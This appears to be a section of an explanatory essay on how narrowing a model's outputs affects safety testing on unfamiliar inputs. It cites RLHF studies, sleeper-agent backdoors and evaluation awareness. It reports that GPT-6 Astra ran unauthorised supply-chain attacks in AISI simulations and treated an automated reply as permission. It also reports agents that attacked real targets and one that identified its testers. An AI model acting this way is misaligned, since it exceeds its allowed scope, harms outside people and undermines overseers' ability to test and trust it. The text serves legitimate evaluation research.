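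A model that keeps a narrow range of outputs after bad news may have settled on a sensible new plan, or it may still be heading for the blocked corridor. The branching factor can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how many continuations are plausible, not how good they are. A rise in the branching factor means the model has become less predictable than it was in normal conditions, but it could also serve as a warning that something unexpected has happened.

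A narrow model can also produce its own unfamiliar context. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical step with two possible tokens, where one has a probability of 99% and the other leads to a completely different continuation. The branching factor at that step is only about 1.06. If the model samples the second token, everything it writes afterwards depends on text that few test runs would have contained.

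### Reward training and new inputs

An early and influential comparison suggests that the training methods that narrow a model's outputs most do not always do worst on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on versions of LLaMA 7B, one of Meta's first open models. It also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the fine-tuned model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one.

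For the first task, the models learned to summarise Reddit posts and were then tested on news articles. For the second, they learned to follow instructions and were then tested on two new sets of instructions, one drawn from other public collections and a harder one in which each request contained several steps. GPT-4 judged whether each output was better than a reference answer.

RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Part of its advantage on unfamiliar inputs came from its higher score on familiar ones, so Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each model's score dropped when the inputs changed. The drops were similar on news articles and on the easier set of new instructions, although on those instructions RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with the fine-tuned model rose by about 3.5 percentage points. RLHF's score dropped much less than the fine-tuned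 model's only on the multi-step instructions.

RLHF also narrowed the outputs. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and the RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in both phrasing and meaning. A third measure, of contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which Kirk and colleagues take as evidence that the model had drifted toward a general style regardless of the input. Raising the KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, reduced variety further and lowered performance.

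These results are evidence against a simple link between narrow outputs and brittleness, but they don't show that narrowing helps a model generalise. The loss of variety appeared in summarisation, where RLHF's score dropped about as much as the fine-tuned model's. The clearest gain on new inputs appeared in instruction following, where early tests had found no meaningful difference in variety. The reward model may explain part of RLHF's success, because its scoring transferred well to a new subject. It matched human preferences on 75.8% of pairs of Reddit summaries and 71.6% of pairs of news summaries. RLHF could do worse where the reward model starts to score bad answers above good ones.

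Kirk and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmful requests. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended the comparison to safety, again using LLaMA 7B. They tested RLHF, DPO and two related methods. KTO learns from individual answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs, and ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one step, with no KL penalty. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests at a temperature of 1. The familiar requests came from the same collection as the safety training data, and the others from two separate collections.

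| Method | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| RLHF | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

DPO and RLHF held up best on the unfamiliar requests, and they refused few harmless ones: at most 2.2% on any of the safety tests for DPO, and 5.2% for RLHF. ORPO was the only one of the four preference-training methods that didn't reduce variety of meaning compared with supervised fine-tuning, and it did worst of the four on both unfamiliar sets.

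The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less fair because that model learned only from general instructions, while the four preference-training methods also learned from safety examples. Those four shared the same data, so they can be compared more directly. But four methods are too few to establish that narrowing improves safety, and their overall diversity scores, which combined three measures, were close together. Janiak and colleagues add that safety datasets cover so many subjects that it is hard to say which requests are unfamiliar.

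Even the best results on familiar requests poorly predicted results on unfamiliar ones. DPO's failure rate was about seven times as high on BeaverTails as on familiar requests. RLHF's more than tripled on BeaverTails but fell by more than half on DataAdvisor. A developer who knew only the failure rate on familiar requests could not have estimated the other rates by adding a fixed safety margin.

Lowering the temperature to 0.1 made the models more repeatable but did little to make them safer. On BeaverTails, RLHF's failure rate rose from 17.9% to 18.0%, and DPO's rose from 11.0% to 12.6%. Best-of-16 sampling's failure rate on DataAdvisor rose from 73.9% to 88.1%, probably because 16 similar answers are less likely to include a safe one for the reward model to pick.

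### Models that match in one test and differ in another

Two models can also get the same score on familiar inputs but behave differently on unfamiliar ones. For the 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models in the same way, changing only the random seed that set details such as the starting weights. Image classifiers in the same group had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs but differed much more on distorted versions of them. Models trained to detect eye disease in scans also performed similarly on images from familiar equipment but differently on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

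D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when many models fit its data equally well. An ordinary test can't tell these models apart because it draws on the same kind of data. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since a standard image classifier gives the same output every time it receives the same image. The study compared models trained with different random seeds, not different amounts of alignment training. It therefore explains why test scores can mislead, but it doesn't show that narrowing a model's outputs makes the problem worse.

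Recent tests of OpenAI's models show how much a safety comparison can depend on the setting. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In browsing and workplace tests, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or bypassing controls.

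The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release and found the opposite order. It published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* on 28 September 2026. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on, and these attacks were outside the scope of the task. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). All runs were simulated, and the filters that normally block such activity were off.

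| Setting | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Serious warnings across 54,218 tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI's simulated security test | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The figures in the first row come from *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. Socket adds that even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra triggered more warnings than Sol for one type of behaviour, searching for login credentials.

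The two tests don't contradict each other, because they gave the models different tasks and opportunities and counted different things. Skill may also explain part of the reversal, because Astra is much better at hacking and so more likely to complete an attack it attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that in another AISI test, Sol never broke into a simulated company network, while Astra succeeded in every run it finished. Skill can't explain the whole difference if Astra also attempted more attacks, and AISI did find a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general.

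Neither organisation's results show that narrowing caused the behaviour. The comparison used finished commercial models, which differ in many ways, and included no base models. Astra's behaviour also varied between runs, about seven in ten of which ended without a completed attack.

If runs are independent, ten runs of AISI's test would have had a 97% chance of including at least one completed attack by Astra. Repeating the test was therefore easier than building a setting in which the behaviour could occur. Tens of thousands of ordinary coding tasks might not have provided such a setting.

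### When the model can recognise the test

A model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use because of which inputs the tester happened to choose. It could also differ because the model detects that someone is testing it, an ability developers call evaluation awareness. The model then recognises the test itself as a familiar input, so good behaviour there may not carry over to real use.

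In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built an extreme case by training models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular cue, such as a later year. The hidden behaviour often survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its cue more precisely, so that it behaved well in more tests.

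A model like this could give the same safe answer in a million test runs and still fail whenever a prompt contained the cue. On the failure curve, adding the cue moves the input from far before the boundary to far past it in a single step. The experiment shows that neither steady test results nor further safety training can rule out this behaviour. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces the behaviour, because the researchers put it there themselves.

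Evaluation awareness can distort a measured failure rate even without a deliberate cue. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. The measured failure rate would be 1%. Running the test 10,000 times instead of 100 would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. To correct it, the tester would have to know how often the model had recognised the test and how that changed its behaviour.

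Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it might take risks that it would avoid if real people could be harmed. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this kind of awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, since the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. The rate of out-of-scope attacks in an equivalent real setting could therefore be higher or lower than 29.2%. OpenAI also says that evaluation awareness limits what its own alignment tests show about behaviour elsewhere.

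Test environments can reveal a lot to the model being tested. In April 2026, AISI described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated system on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some research activities. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often models recognise tests or whether they behave differently when they do.

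AISI has also seen agents exceed their instructions outside a simulation. In July 2026, it discovered that agents in one of its security tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. This happened in ten of 122 runs, which covered several models. It is unclear from the incident whether the agents thought those targets were part of the test.

### Keeping the model inside its tested range

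Someone who favors narrowing can accept all this and restrict the model to inputs like those tested. In the illustration, the sharp model almost never fails on the familiar side of the boundary, so narrowing would help anyone who could keep the inputs on that side.

This approach requires software that can check whether each request falls within the tested range. A form with fixed fields makes this fairly easy. An airline could let its AI agent handle only changes to single-carrier bookings below a certain price and have software send all other requests to staff. A general-purpose assistant that accepts any text has no comparable limits, and imposing them would remove most of its usefulness.

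Agents also need limits on what they can do, because each tool result is a new input that may be untested. Written instructions may not be enough. AISI rewrote the instructions in its Astra test to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated that reply as approval.

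A technical barrier doesn't depend on the model following instructions. If the airline's software rejects any refund above $100, the agent can't issue a larger one, however it interprets a message. But such barriers can fail. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during security tests, after a misconfiguration left a testing environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security also reports that AISI has warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

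### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When a developer can't define the permitted range in advance, software can try to detect unfamiliar requests as they arrive and send them to a person. Even an imperfect detector could help. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unfamiliar and the model fails on all 100. A detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar requests and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones would reduce the failures from 100 to 10. It would also send staff 585 requests, only 90 of them unfamiliar.

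The detector can work this well only if it measures the kind of unfamiliarity that causes failures. A common approach converts each request into numbers that represent its meaning and checks how close it is to the training prompts. When Janiak and colleagues applied this method to their test sets, the summarisation tasks and the general instructions from other collections were less similar to the training prompts. The multi-step instructions were harder than the training prompts, but their wording wasn't unusual. Kirk and colleagues had found the largest difference between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning on that kind of instruction, so a detector based on similarity could miss a shift that matters.

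A hidden cue, such as a changed year in the prompt, would be even harder to detect because almost all of the text would still be familiar. The detector might instead use signs of the model's uncertainty, such as a rise in the branching factor or disagreement between runs. This works only if the model becomes less certain on the inputs it handles badly, and heavy narrowing of its outputs can weaken both signals.

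A detector's warning also has to come before the agent acts, and if no one is available to take over, the detector can do little more than block the task.

### Changing the wording and the setting

Developers can also reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs by testing reworded prompts, different tools and altered permissions. A model with a narrow range of outputs needs fewer repeat runs of each test, which leaves more runs for these variations.

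A narrow model can also make a boundary easier to find. Suppose the model handles one request correctly but fails on another ten units further along. By repeatedly testing the midpoint and halving the interval, a developer could narrow the gap to about 0.3 units in five runs. The sharp model's failure rate rises from 5% to 95% over roughly that distance. The gradual model's failure rate takes ten times the distance to rise as much, so its results would be inconsistent over much more of the interval and the developer would need to repeat tests to locate the boundary.

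This search has to start from a known failure, and real requests can differ in thousands of ways. For example, finding the point at which bookings become too complicated for the model doesn't show where it fails when the customer writes in another language. Even a failure that affects one in 100 variations of a prompt takes about 300 random variations to find reliably, and those have to resemble what users will write. Paraphrases from another language model may all be clearer than a hurried customer's message.

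As with any test of invariance, someone also has to judge which variations should change the answer. Without that judgment, a tester might mistake a correct response to a relevant detail for brittleness, or training the model to give the same answer to every variation might spread an error to all of them. Once developers train a model on these variations, they become familiar inputs, so the next round of testing needs new ones.

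In its test of Astra, AISI changed the instructions, compared several models and drew on what it had learned from earlier incidents. It believes that these methods can be scaled up considerably to find related failures. However, it says that a full assessment would require finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and it calls how to do this "an urgent and open technical question".
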